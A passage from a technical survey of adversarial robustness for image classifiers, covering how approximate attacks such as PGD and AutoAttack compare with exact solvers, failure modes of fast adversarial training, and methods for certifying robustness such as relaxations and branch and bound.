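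A distance that is 4% too large gives a wrong verdict only if the true radius is just below the budget. An image with a radius of 0.097 would appear to have one of about 0.101, so an evaluator would wrongly count it as robust at ε = 0.1. The same error would not change the verdict at ε = 0.08 or 0.12. A small average error in distance can therefore cause many wrong verdicts if many images have a radius just below the budget.

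Approximate attacks might fall further short of the best attack in other settings. The networks in this study were small, with between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and the adversarially trained ones classified only about half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also excluded the cases in which the solver could not prove that it had found the closest adversarial example, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, and these may well be the harder ones.

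They also report that the attacks' distance was within 1/255 of the true distance for 98.4% of CIFAR-10 images. This is less strict than it sounds, because the true distances on at least one of their ordinarily trained networks only reach about 8/255.

### Networks too large for an exact answer

The networks that people seriously try to make robust are far bigger. The smallest that Gowal and colleagues trained has 36 million parameters, 450 times as many as the largest in Marro and Lombardi's comparison. At that size, researchers can only bound the true radius of an image, from below with a certificate and from above with an attack. The two bounds can be far apart even on MNIST. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that PGD found distances 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified ones, on networks trained either ordinarily or adversarially.

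Loose certificates probably account for most of this gap. On small ordinarily trained networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified ℓ∞ distance was less than half the true distance, whereas the attacks in the exact comparisons were off by roughly 2% to 12% on average. But this is an extrapolation from small networks to large ones, and it assumes that the attack suits the network.

That assumption has failed badly for some defences. Liao and colleagues' high-level guided denoiser, an ImageNet defence from 2017, tries to remove adversarial changes before classification. Uesato and colleagues list its accuracy as 75% under the original evaluation, with a budget of 2/255, and 0% under a stronger attack, so the original evaluation had missed an adversarial example for every image the defence seemed to protect.

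### AutoAttack

By 2020, so many defences had failed when re-examined that it was hard to tell which new ones worked. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many overestimates of robustness to how people ran PGD, particularly its step size and loss.

PGD normally uses a fixed step size, and its results depend heavily on that size. With a poor choice, the loss levels off after a few steps, so running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 100 may add nothing. A large number of steps is therefore weak evidence of a strong attack. Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget so that it can explore the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent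 steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

The gradient of cross-entropy vanishes when the network is very confident. If the correct label's score is 2 higher than the only other score, the wrong label gets a probability of 0.12 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the network's answer on any image, but it lowers the wrong label's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, and PGD never moves. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

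Their remedy is a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

> −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where z_y is the score of the correct label. The numerator is the margin. For scores of 5, 3 and 1 with the first label correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 for scores of 500, 300 and 100. A positive value means that the network is wrong.

On average, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The version of ordinary PGD that most often did best reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the negative margin. Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size, reduced it to 54.00% and 49.46% with the same two losses, and to 48.53% with the new loss.

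AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them for each defence:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD on a version of the new loss that aims at nine different wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the closest error instead of the highest loss within a budget.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only observes the network's outputs, up to 5,000 times per image.

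Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but two networks, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. Some of the papers had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defence and say explicitly that it is not the best possible attack. Its settings are the same for every network, so it cannot replace an adaptive attack.

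### How published figures have changed

The figures for well-known adversarially trained networks have mostly fallen by a few points. The later figures in the first four rows below are the best evaluations that Pintor and colleagues listed in 2021. The last row comes from Gowal and colleagues, who ran both attacks themselves.

| Network | Budget | Earlier accuracy | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
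| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 (ℓ∞) | 89.3% | 88.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 45.8% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 network trained with extra unlabelled images, 2019 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 examples | 0.5 (ℓ2) | 67.9% | 66.4% |
| Large CIFAR-10 network trained with MART, 2020 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 71.08% | 60.63% |

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is the most reassuring case. The seven-step attack they had used in training left it with 50.0% accuracy. Increasing the attack to 20 steps lowered that by 4.2 points, and everything other researchers tried over the next four years lowered it by less than 2 more.

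MART is a variant of adversarial training whose loss treats correctly and incorrectly classified examples differently. Gowal and colleagues found that it tends to produce moderate gradient masking against weak attacks such as 20-step PGD. If they had stopped at the 71% accuracy measured with that attack, their MART network would have looked like a large advance on the best networks of the time. The same attack overestimated the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network under attack by only 1.8 points, so one can't correct PGD results by subtracting a standard amount.

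Strong attacks now tend to give similar results. Gowal and colleagues tested two published networks with their own set of attacks and measured robust accuracies of 53.38% and 59.47%, compared with 53.42% and 59.53% under AutoAttack. The differences correspond to about five images in 10,000. However, both sets of attacks rely on Auto-PGD, so some agreement is expected. Pintor and colleagues warn that most attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together. They cite the Ensemble Diversity defence, against which the projected-gradient attacks all failed in a similar way. Including attacks that work differently, such as Square Attack, gives some protection against this.

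Robustness has improved by more than these revisions. In 2020 Gowal and colleagues raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 from 59.53% to 65.88% with extra unlabelled images, and from 53.74% to 57.20% without them, mainly by combining larger networks, a different activation function and averaged weights. These accuracies are still upper bounds, so a new attack could erase a lead of half a point, though it is unlikely to erase a lead of six points if both networks were trained similarly.

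### Averages and single inputs

Good attacks measure average robustness accurately enough to show that adversarial training works and to rank methods that differ by a few points, provided that the networks do not mask their gradients.

A guarantee applies to one particular input, so a good average is much less helpful here. In Tjeng and colleagues' adversarially trained network, 0.8% of the digits that survived PGD still had an adversarial example within the budget. In the network trained for a budget of 0.4, the figure was 16%. PGD's output doesn't distinguish these digits from the robust ones, and an attacker who can choose which image to alter needs only one of them. The rates are known only because an exact solver could check every digit, which it can't do for a large network.

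Marro and Lombardi nonetheless propose using attacks to protect single inputs. Their scheme, Counter-Attack, runs an attack on every incoming input and flags the input if the attack finds a differently classified point within ε. With an exact attack, the scheme catches every change of at most ε that alters the label. If someone has changed x into x′ in this way, then x is itself a differently classified point within ε of x′, so the attack on x′ must find one. However, an exact attack requires solving an NP-hard problem for each input, and the scheme also flags unmodified inputs that lie near a decision boundary.

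A defence that relies on an approximate attack misses some altered inputs. Marro and Lombardi suggest correcting for this, since the attacks in their experiments overestimated distances by a predictable amount. For example, if the attack's distance were never more than 10% too large, flagging every input with a measured distance up to 1.1ε would restore the guarantee. But this requires a bound on the worst-case error, which an average error of 2% or 4% does not provide. Carlini and colleagues saw individual errors ten times that size on a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. On a network too large for an exact solver, nobody can check how large the safety margin would have to be.

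## What happens when a model is trained against an approximate attack

Testing a finished network with a weak attack gives a misleading figure but doesn't change the network. In training, every update lowers the loss at the points the attack found, either by making the network more robust or by changing it so that the attack ends at harmless points and misses the harmful ones. Nothing in the training loop favours the first. An attack that finds most harmful points on one network can therefore miss many on a network trained against it. The thermometer-encoded network may be an example, since it did far better under its own training attack than under a stronger one.

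### What one-step training minimises

Training on FGSM examples is simple enough to work out what it minimises. Finlay and colleagues derive the answer as follows:

1. Close to x, the loss is nearly linear, so L(x + δ) = L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ plus terms of order ε².
2. Among all changes with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the largest value of ∇L(x)·δ is ε times the dual norm of ∇L(x), just as for a linear classifier.
3. For an ℓ∞ budget, the FGSM step ε·sign(∇L(x)) reaches this value, and the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm.

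Averaged over the training data, the loss at the FGSM points is therefore, up to terms of order ε²,

> the average of [ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁ ].

One-step training is approximately ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. In Finlay and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, FGSM training with very small perturbations reduced the largest gradient norm on the test images from 85 to 36. An ℓ2 attack of length 0.1 could then fool the network on about 24% of images, down from 54%. But PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 still fooled it on 93%.

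The derivation drops terms that describe the curvature of the loss. If s is the vector of gradient signs and H the matrix of second derivatives, the largest dropped term is normally ½ε²·sᵀHs. The more sharply the loss curves, the smaller ε must be to keep this term small. An FGSM step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so the term can reach ½ × 1.74², or about 1.5, times the largest curvature in any direction. The gradient penalty does not limit this curvature, and training can lower the loss at the FGSM point by making the curvature along s more negative.

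Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget is 0.1, and the loss after a change (δ₁, δ₂) is

> 0.5 + 0.5δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ − k·δ₁·δ₂,

where k depends on the weights. The gradient at the original image is (0.5, 0.5) whatever k is, so FGSM always moves to (0.1, 0.1).

| k | Loss at the FGSM point | Worst loss within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6, at (0.1, 0.1) |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.8, at (0.1, −0.1) |

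Raising k from 0 to 30 halves the loss measured during training. With two labels, a loss above 0.69 means the model misclassifies the input, so the same update gives a previously robust input an adversarial example. In a ReLU network, the bending comes mostly from units that switch on or off within the perturbation budget, but the effect is similar.

### Label leaking

Mądry and colleagues saw such a failure when they trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples with a budget of 8 levels. These are the accuracies for their larger network:

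| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones, an effect called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, so a network can learn to infer the label from the change. Mądry and colleagues attribute the problem to the restricted set of FGSM examples, which is easy to overfit. With smaller budgets, the loss is often close to linear, so FGSM and PGD find similar points and FGSM is a reasonable training attack.

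Even without running PGD on this network, an evaluator could have found that 95.1% was far too high. PGD examples made for an ordinarily trained network lowered this network's accuracy to 56.5%, and those made for a second FGSM-trained copy lowered it to 0.0%. The two FGSM-trained networks started from different random weights, so FGSM training seems to produce much the same weakness each time.

### Catastrophic overfitting

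One-step training seemed unpromising until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made it work by starting FGSM from a random point in the allowed region. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD, restarted ten times.

| Training attack | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
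| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

In the runs that ended at 0%, accuracy under PGD rose at first and then suddenly dropped to zero, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. As a remedy, they periodically ran PGD on a small batch of training images and stopped training when accuracy fell. This preserved some robustness but greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

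They also checked two small MNIST networks with an exact solver, because FGSM training might only have made a network's errors harder for PGD to find. At a budget of 0.1, the solver proved the FGSM-trained network robust on 96.8% of the test digits and the PGD-trained one on 96.7%. This shows that weak training attacks can produce real robustness. However, they had trained both networks for a budget of 0.3, where the solver could not finish, so the proof covers a much easier case.

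Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained the same kind of network on plain FGSM examples at 8/255 and measured its accuracy on test images during the collapse. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass over the training images), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then FGSM had been a good attack, with the average loss under PGD never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM.

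They also tracked gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear within that budget, in which case FGSM finds the worst change exactly. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the image was almost unrelated to the gradient nearby.

A network with a single layer of four filters collapsed in the same way, and its cause could be identified. A filter is a small pattern of weights that the network applies to each patch of the image. One of the four had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. On an unaltered image most of its ReLUs were off, but a little noise switched nearly half of them on. The gradient at the unaltered image therefore did not reflect most of the filter's effect, just as it did not reflect the hidden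 unit's effect in the two-coordinate example at the start. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks, so this way of collapsing may not be the usual one.

### Why random starts help, and other remedies

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts work by making the training examples more varied. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network rarely trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD and then pushing every pixel's change to +ε or −ε. The resulting network had 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so the network did not need to train on smaller changes.

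Their own explanation is that a random start followed by clipping shortens the change on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With a step of 10/255, the average change is about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with that shorter step and no randomness gave 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full FGSM step, all with early stopping. This is strong evidence that the random start helps by shortening the step rather than by adding variety, at least at this budget.

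Random starts only postpone collapse. They raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy was 0% again at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports no collapse with a step of only 4/255, though such a short step cannot reach most of an 8/255 budget.

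Other remedies change the attack or the network during training. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes training on plain FGSM examples and switching to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust without random starts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment to the training loss, which pushes the network to stay nearly linear within the budget. It prevented collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs, but it makes FGSM training take about three times as long because it requires differentiating through a gradient.

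None of this fully explains catastrophic overfitting. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found no collapse under plain FGSM training at 2/255 or 4/255, which fits the later success of one-step attacks in large-scale ImageNet training. At 6/255, FGSM with random starts collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. They were unable to repeat the ImageNet runs many times, so this result may be due to chance. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) judged that the existing remedies, including GradAlign, still did not adequately explain the mechanism.

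### The argument from Danskin's theorem

Even if the attack always found the worst change, the training loop would still rely on Danskin's theorem, because it holds that change fixed while it updates the weights. For a single input, Mądry and colleagues' argument runs as follows:

1. The set S of allowed changes is closed and bounded.
2. For each δ in S, the loss is differentiable in the weights θ, and its gradient varies continuously with θ and δ.
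3. Danskin's theorem: given 1 and 2, if the weights move in a direction h, the worst-case loss changes at a rate equal to the largest value of h·∇L(θ, x + δ*, y) over all the changes δ* that are worst at θ.
4. The attack returns one of these worst changes, δ̄.
5. Therefore a small enough step against ∇L(θ, x + δ̄, y) lowers the worst-case loss, unless this gradient is zero.

Premise 1 holds for every budget considered here. Mądry and colleagues concede that premises 2 and 4 do not hold.

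Premise 2 fails because ReLUs have a kink at zero, and max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several values, have kinks too. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks take up no volume, so training will never land exactly on one. That argument works for random points, but an attack looks for maxima, and a piecewise linear function can only have a sharp peak at a kink. PGD's finite steps will rarely hit the peak exactly, but they may end close to it, where a tiny change in the weights can change the gradient a lot. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for functions with kinks, but it still requires at least one change to the input that truly maximises the loss. If the attack finds a change that doesn't, the gradient can be zero and training stalls, even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

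Premise 4 fails because PGD may stop at a local maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concludes that the theorem "does not strictly apply". Mądry and colleagues reply that the theorem still applies to a smaller set of changes, S′, over which that local maximum is the true maximum. The update then lowers the worst-case loss over S′, and if that maximum is an adversarial example, the update makes progress against it.

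The reply is correct about a single update but does not show that training produces robust networks. One can choose S′ only after seeing where the attack stopped, and S′ changes with every update, so there is no fixed quantity that training keeps lowering. The reply also applies to FGSM. If S′ contains only the FGSM point, that point is the worst change in S′, and each update lowers the loss there. Yet FGSM training can end with 0% accuracy under PGD. The reply holds both when training succeeds and when it ends in catastrophic overfitting, so the case for PGD has to rest on how well PGD searches.

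### A step that raises the worst-case loss

Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) object to step 5 in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*. They give a counterexample in which the attack finds a worst change exactly, but a training step that uses the gradient at that change increases the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

The gap is in the proof of step 5. Mądry and colleagues show that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient at δ̄, and conclude that it falls when they move the opposite way. That inference is valid for a smooth function, but the maximum of several functions can rise in both directions, as |t| does at t = 0. Step 5 holds if there is only one worst change, because the worst-case loss is then differentiable, but it can fail if several changes tie for worst.

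Training against one worst-case change can increase the worst-case loss, as an example with two weights and two allowed changes shows. Let the loss be 1 + u + 2v after change A and 1 + u − 2v after change B, where the weights u and v are both currently 0. Both losses are 1, so A and B are equally bad. Suppose the attack returns A, where the gradient of the loss is (1, 2). A gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 moves the weights to (−0.1, −0.2). The loss at A falls to 0.5, but the loss at B rises to 1.3, which is the new worst case. With any learning rate η, the loss at B becomes 1 + 3η, so a smaller learning rate does not prevent the increase. Lowering u alone would have reduced both losses.

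Latorre and colleagues' alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), uses several adversarial examples for each update. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how DDi looks for the weighted average of the adversarial examples' gradients that gives the steepest descent. In the example, the gradients at A and B are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and weighting them equally produces (1, 0), which gives the better step.

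### How much the counterexample matters

Near ties between worst changes cause almost the same trouble as exact ties, which may be rare. If the loss at B starts at 0.99 instead of 1, A is the only worst change, but step 5 holds only for steps smaller than about 0.003. A step of 0.1 still raises the worst-case loss to 1.29. Mądry and colleagues' experiments suggest that near ties are common. On each image they examined, PGD reached many separate maxima with similar losses, which is the same result that made the inner maximisation look manageable.

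Training can still succeed after a step that raises the worst-case loss. In the example, B is the worst change after the first step, so an accurate attack finds it next time. A second step of 0.1, now against B's gradient, brings the weights to (−0.2, 0) and both losses to 0.8, so the worst-case loss has gone from 1 to 1.3 to 0.8. Training usually recovers like this when the losses are convex in the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states Danskin's theorem for that case, where the gradient at any worst change is a subgradient, a generalised slope, of the worst-case loss. Repeated subgradient steps of suitably shrinking size approach the minimum even if some of them increase the loss. Neural network losses are not convex in the weights, so this explains why training might work but does not prove that it does.

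In practice, training also averages gradients over a batch of images and starts PGD from a new random point each time, so different updates may be based on different maxima. This probably has some of the effect that DDi produces deliberately.

In Latorre and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, DDi found better directions than PGD, and robustness rose faster early in training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales a network's internal values using averages over the batch). PGD training still gave better results for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, the usual design, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Their counterexample refutes the claimed guarantee, but there is little sign that correcting the error would make standard networks more robust.

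### What a stronger training attack buys and costs

Xu, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) report in *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* that an update with the usual seven PGD steps takes eight times as much computation as an ordinary update. FGSM training takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. "Free" adversarial training avoids this extra computation by using one backward pass to update both the image and the weights, but it has to process each batch several times in a row.

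In Wong and colleagues' table, seven-step PGD achieved robust accuracy 4.6 points higher than the best FGSM version but took 5.7 times as long, partly because it ran for more epochs. FGSM reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes, compared with 17.5 for seven-step PGD and 17.4 for the free method. Mądry and colleagues' original PGD training took about 83 hours on the same hardware, although it used a larger network. Most of the reduction from 83 hours to six minutes came from the smaller network, better learning-rate schedules and faster arithmetic, since PGD training with the same changes took less than 18 minutes. Using the weaker attack cut the time by a further factor of about 2.8.

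Training against stronger attacks helps more at larger perturbation budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report 45.60% for FGSM with a random start and 50.48% for ten-step PGD at 8/255, a difference of 4.9 points. At 16/255, the figures were 22.24% and 30.65%, a difference of 8.4 points. Training with two-step PGD also led to catastrophic overfitting at large enough budgets. Up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10, all the methods they compared performed almost equally well.

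Strengthening the training attack also seems to bring diminishing returns. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 50.48% accuracy by training with ten-step PGD, and Wong and colleagues reached 50.69% with seven-step PGD, using the same architecture and test attack. The training runs differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per update, because training already attacks each image from a new random point in every epoch.

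Training against a strong attack also requires a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on PGD examples, some learned to give the same answer for every image, even though networks of that size were accurate after ordinary training. Larger networks avoided this and reached a lower loss on adversarial examples.

### Robust overfitting is a different problem

Robust overfitting, which is not caused by a weak attack, can also make accuracy under attack fall late in training. The network keeps improving on adversarially altered training images but gradually gets worse on altered test images. Like ordinary overfitting, this is a failure to generalise from the training set. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter drew attention to it in 2020 and recommended stopping training early.

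Running a strong attack on the training images distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. Accuracy under the attack is close to zero after catastrophic overfitting, whereas with robust overfitting it stays high and only the test accuracy declines. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with GradAlign for more than 30 epochs made test robustness slightly worse, although it had prevented catastrophic overfitting. They conclude that the two problems need separate remedies. Even an exact attack would not by itself prevent robust overfitting, because it would find the worst changes only to the training images.

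## How robustness is certified: exact solvers, relaxations and random smoothing

Adversarial training can make a network robust on a given image without proving that it is. Exact methods can prove this by working through the ways the network's ReLUs can switch on and off. Relaxations are much faster, but their lower bound on the margin may be far too low. The best current tools combine both approaches.

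### Splitting a ReLU into cases

The small network that misled PGD earlier is easy to verify exactly. Its margin is

> m(x) = 2 − 0.5·ReLU(x + 2) − 4·ReLU(−x − 0.5),

and its true radius at x = 0 is 6/7, or about 0.857. Take a budget of 0.8. The first unit's input then lies between 1.2 and 2.8, so the unit is always on and simply outputs x + 2. The second unit's input lies between −1.3 and 0.3, so there are two cases:

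- If the unit is off, x is at least −0.5 and the margin is 1 − 0.5x. Its lowest value is 0.6, at x = 0.8.
- If the unit is on, x is at most −0.5 and the margin is 3 + 3.5x. Its lowest value is 0.2, at x = −0.8.

Both values are positive, so the network is robust at a budget of 0.8. Larger networks need a linear program for each case, and n undecided ReLUs produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

Mixed-integer programming describes all the cases at once. For a ReLU with output y and an input z between l (negative) and u (positive), Tjeng and colleagues write

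> y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

If a is 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The variable a therefore records whether the unit is on. A general-purpose solver can minimise the margin subject to these constraints. Only undecided ReLUs need such a variable, as *SART* (2026) explains.

The solver first lets each binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The minimum of that program is a lower bound on the true minimum margin. If the bound is negative, the solver fixes one of the variables at 0 and then at 1, and bounds each half separately. PGD only searches for good solutions, and *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) points out that such a search alone cannot guarantee robustness, whereas these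 bounds can.

### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to avoid most of the case splits. It extends the simplex method for linear programs as follows:

1. Treat the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, and let them disagree for now.
2. Adjust the variables until they satisfy all the linear constraints.
3. Pick a ReLU whose output is not max(0, input) and correct it. This may break other constraints, so go back to step 2.
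4. Split a ReLU into its two cases only after correcting it five times.

Reluplex tightens the range of each variable as it runs. If the lower limit of a ReLU's input rises above zero, the unit must be on and no longer needs a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests the solver on 45 collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. On eight simple problems, the commercial solver Gurobi finished three and timed out after four hours on the other five, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. On harder properties, one proof about a single network took 50 hours and about 550,000 splits, and Reluplex timed out on five other checks.

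The cost rose steeply with the budget. For one of the inputs that Katz and colleagues tested, Reluplex proved robustness at five budgets in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Budget | Time for the proof |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 1,331 seconds |
| 0.075 | 4,344 seconds |
| 0.1 | 14,560 seconds |

Making the budget ten times as large made the proof about 2,400 times as slow.

### Interval bounds

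The relaxation that needs the least computation keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. A verifier starts with the range of each pixel, computes the widest possible range for every unit in the first layer, and passes these ranges on to the next layer. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

In the small network with a budget of 0.8, the first unit outputs at most 2.8 and the second at most 0.3. The margin is therefore at least 2 − 0.5 × 2.8 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.6. Because this bound is negative, it does not establish whether the network is robust. The bound is too low because it assumes that both units reach their maximum at the same input, when the first does so only at x = 0.8 and the second only at x = −0.8.

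For budgets ε from 0.5 to 2, the interval bound on the margin is 3 − 4.5ε. This bound reaches zero at ε = 2/3, so it certifies a radius of 2/3, while the true radius is 6/7.

### The triangle relaxation

A tighter relaxation keeps track of how each ReLU's output depends on its input. On a graph with the input z on the horizontal axis, an undecided ReLU is a bent line through (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains this line is the triangle with those three corners. It is also exactly what remains of the mixed-integer constraints when a may take any value between 0 and 1. Its upper side is

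> y ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l).

With a budget of 0.8, the second unit has l = −1.3 and u = 0.3, so its output is at most 0.1875·(z + 1.3). Substituting z = −x − 0.5 turns this limit into 0.15 − 0.1875x. The margin is then at least

> 2 − 0.5·(x + 2) − 4·(0.15 − 0.1875x) = 0.4 + 0.25x,

which is lowest at x = −0.8, where it equals 0.2. This is the true minimum.

| Budget | Interval bound on the margin | Triangle bound | True minimum |
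|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | −1.05 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The triangle certifies the full radius of 6/7 here because its upper side touches the ReLU at both ends of the range, and the lowest margin also lies at an end. It does worse when the lowest margin lies in between. Consider another network, with the margin

> 1.2 − 2·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(x − 0.5),

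at x = 0 with a budget of 1. The true minimum is 0.2, at x = 0.5, so the network is robust. But the triangle allows the first unit to output up to 0.75 at x = 0.5, where it really outputs 0.5. The resulting bound is −0.3, and the verifier cannot tell whether the network is robust.

### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem by whether the first unit is off or on solves this. If the unit is off, x is at most 0 and the margin is always 1.2. If it is on, x is between 0 and 1, the unit outputs exactly x, and the triangle relaxation of the second unit gives a lower bound of 0.2 on the margin. The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

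Branch and bound repeats this on a larger scale. It computes a bound for the whole region, splits a ReLU into cases if the bound is negative, and drops every case whose bound is positive. A tight relaxation lets it drop a case early and skip all further splits within it. If the search ends at a point where the network makes an error, that point is an adversarial example, so the method is complete given enough time.

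Solving a linear program for each case is too slow for large networks. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 verification competition, replaces the triangle's two lower sides with a single line y ≥ αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1. It can then substitute these lines backwards from the output to the pixels, which is fast on graphics processors.

The choice of α strongly affects the bound. In the case above where x is between 0 and 1, setting α to 0 or 1 for the second unit gives a bound of −0.8, whereas α = ½ gives the exact answer of 0.2. The tool improves α by gradient ascent. Like PGD's search, this one may be imperfect, but every value of α gives a valid bound, so a poor search can weaken the certificate but can't make it false. The β in the tool's name refers to a method for including the conditions that each split adds, such as x ≤ 0, in the same computation.

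### The relaxation barrier

Fast verifiers usually solve the triangle relaxation only approximately, so their bounds could be loose because of the approximation or because of the relaxation itself. To find out which, Salman and his co-authors used more than 22 years of processor time in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* to solve the relaxed problem exactly, on MNIST and CIFAR networks with ordinary or robust training. The exact solutions did not significantly narrow the gap between the certified distances and those found by PGD. Better algorithms for the same relaxation would therefore gain little, since most of the looseness comes from relaxing each ReLU separately.

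The barrier applies only to that kind of relaxation, and others can avoid it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes each ReLU separately but considers its inputs individually. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the triangle limits the output to at most (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, this allows an output of 1, although the true output is 0. The limits y ≤ x₁ + 1 and y ≤ x₂ + 1 are also valid, and the second gives the correct value of 0.

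The number of such limits can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit, so a verifier has to pick out the useful ones as it runs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* reports that its fast algorithm based on these limits beats the best possible result under the triangle relaxation. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* uses similar limits inside an exact solver, which then solved smaller MNIST problems seven times as fast as with Gurobi's default method.

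Tighter relaxations can't remove the underlying difficulty, because finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is as hard as verifying the network exactly, which is NP-hard.

### What solvers can handle in 2026

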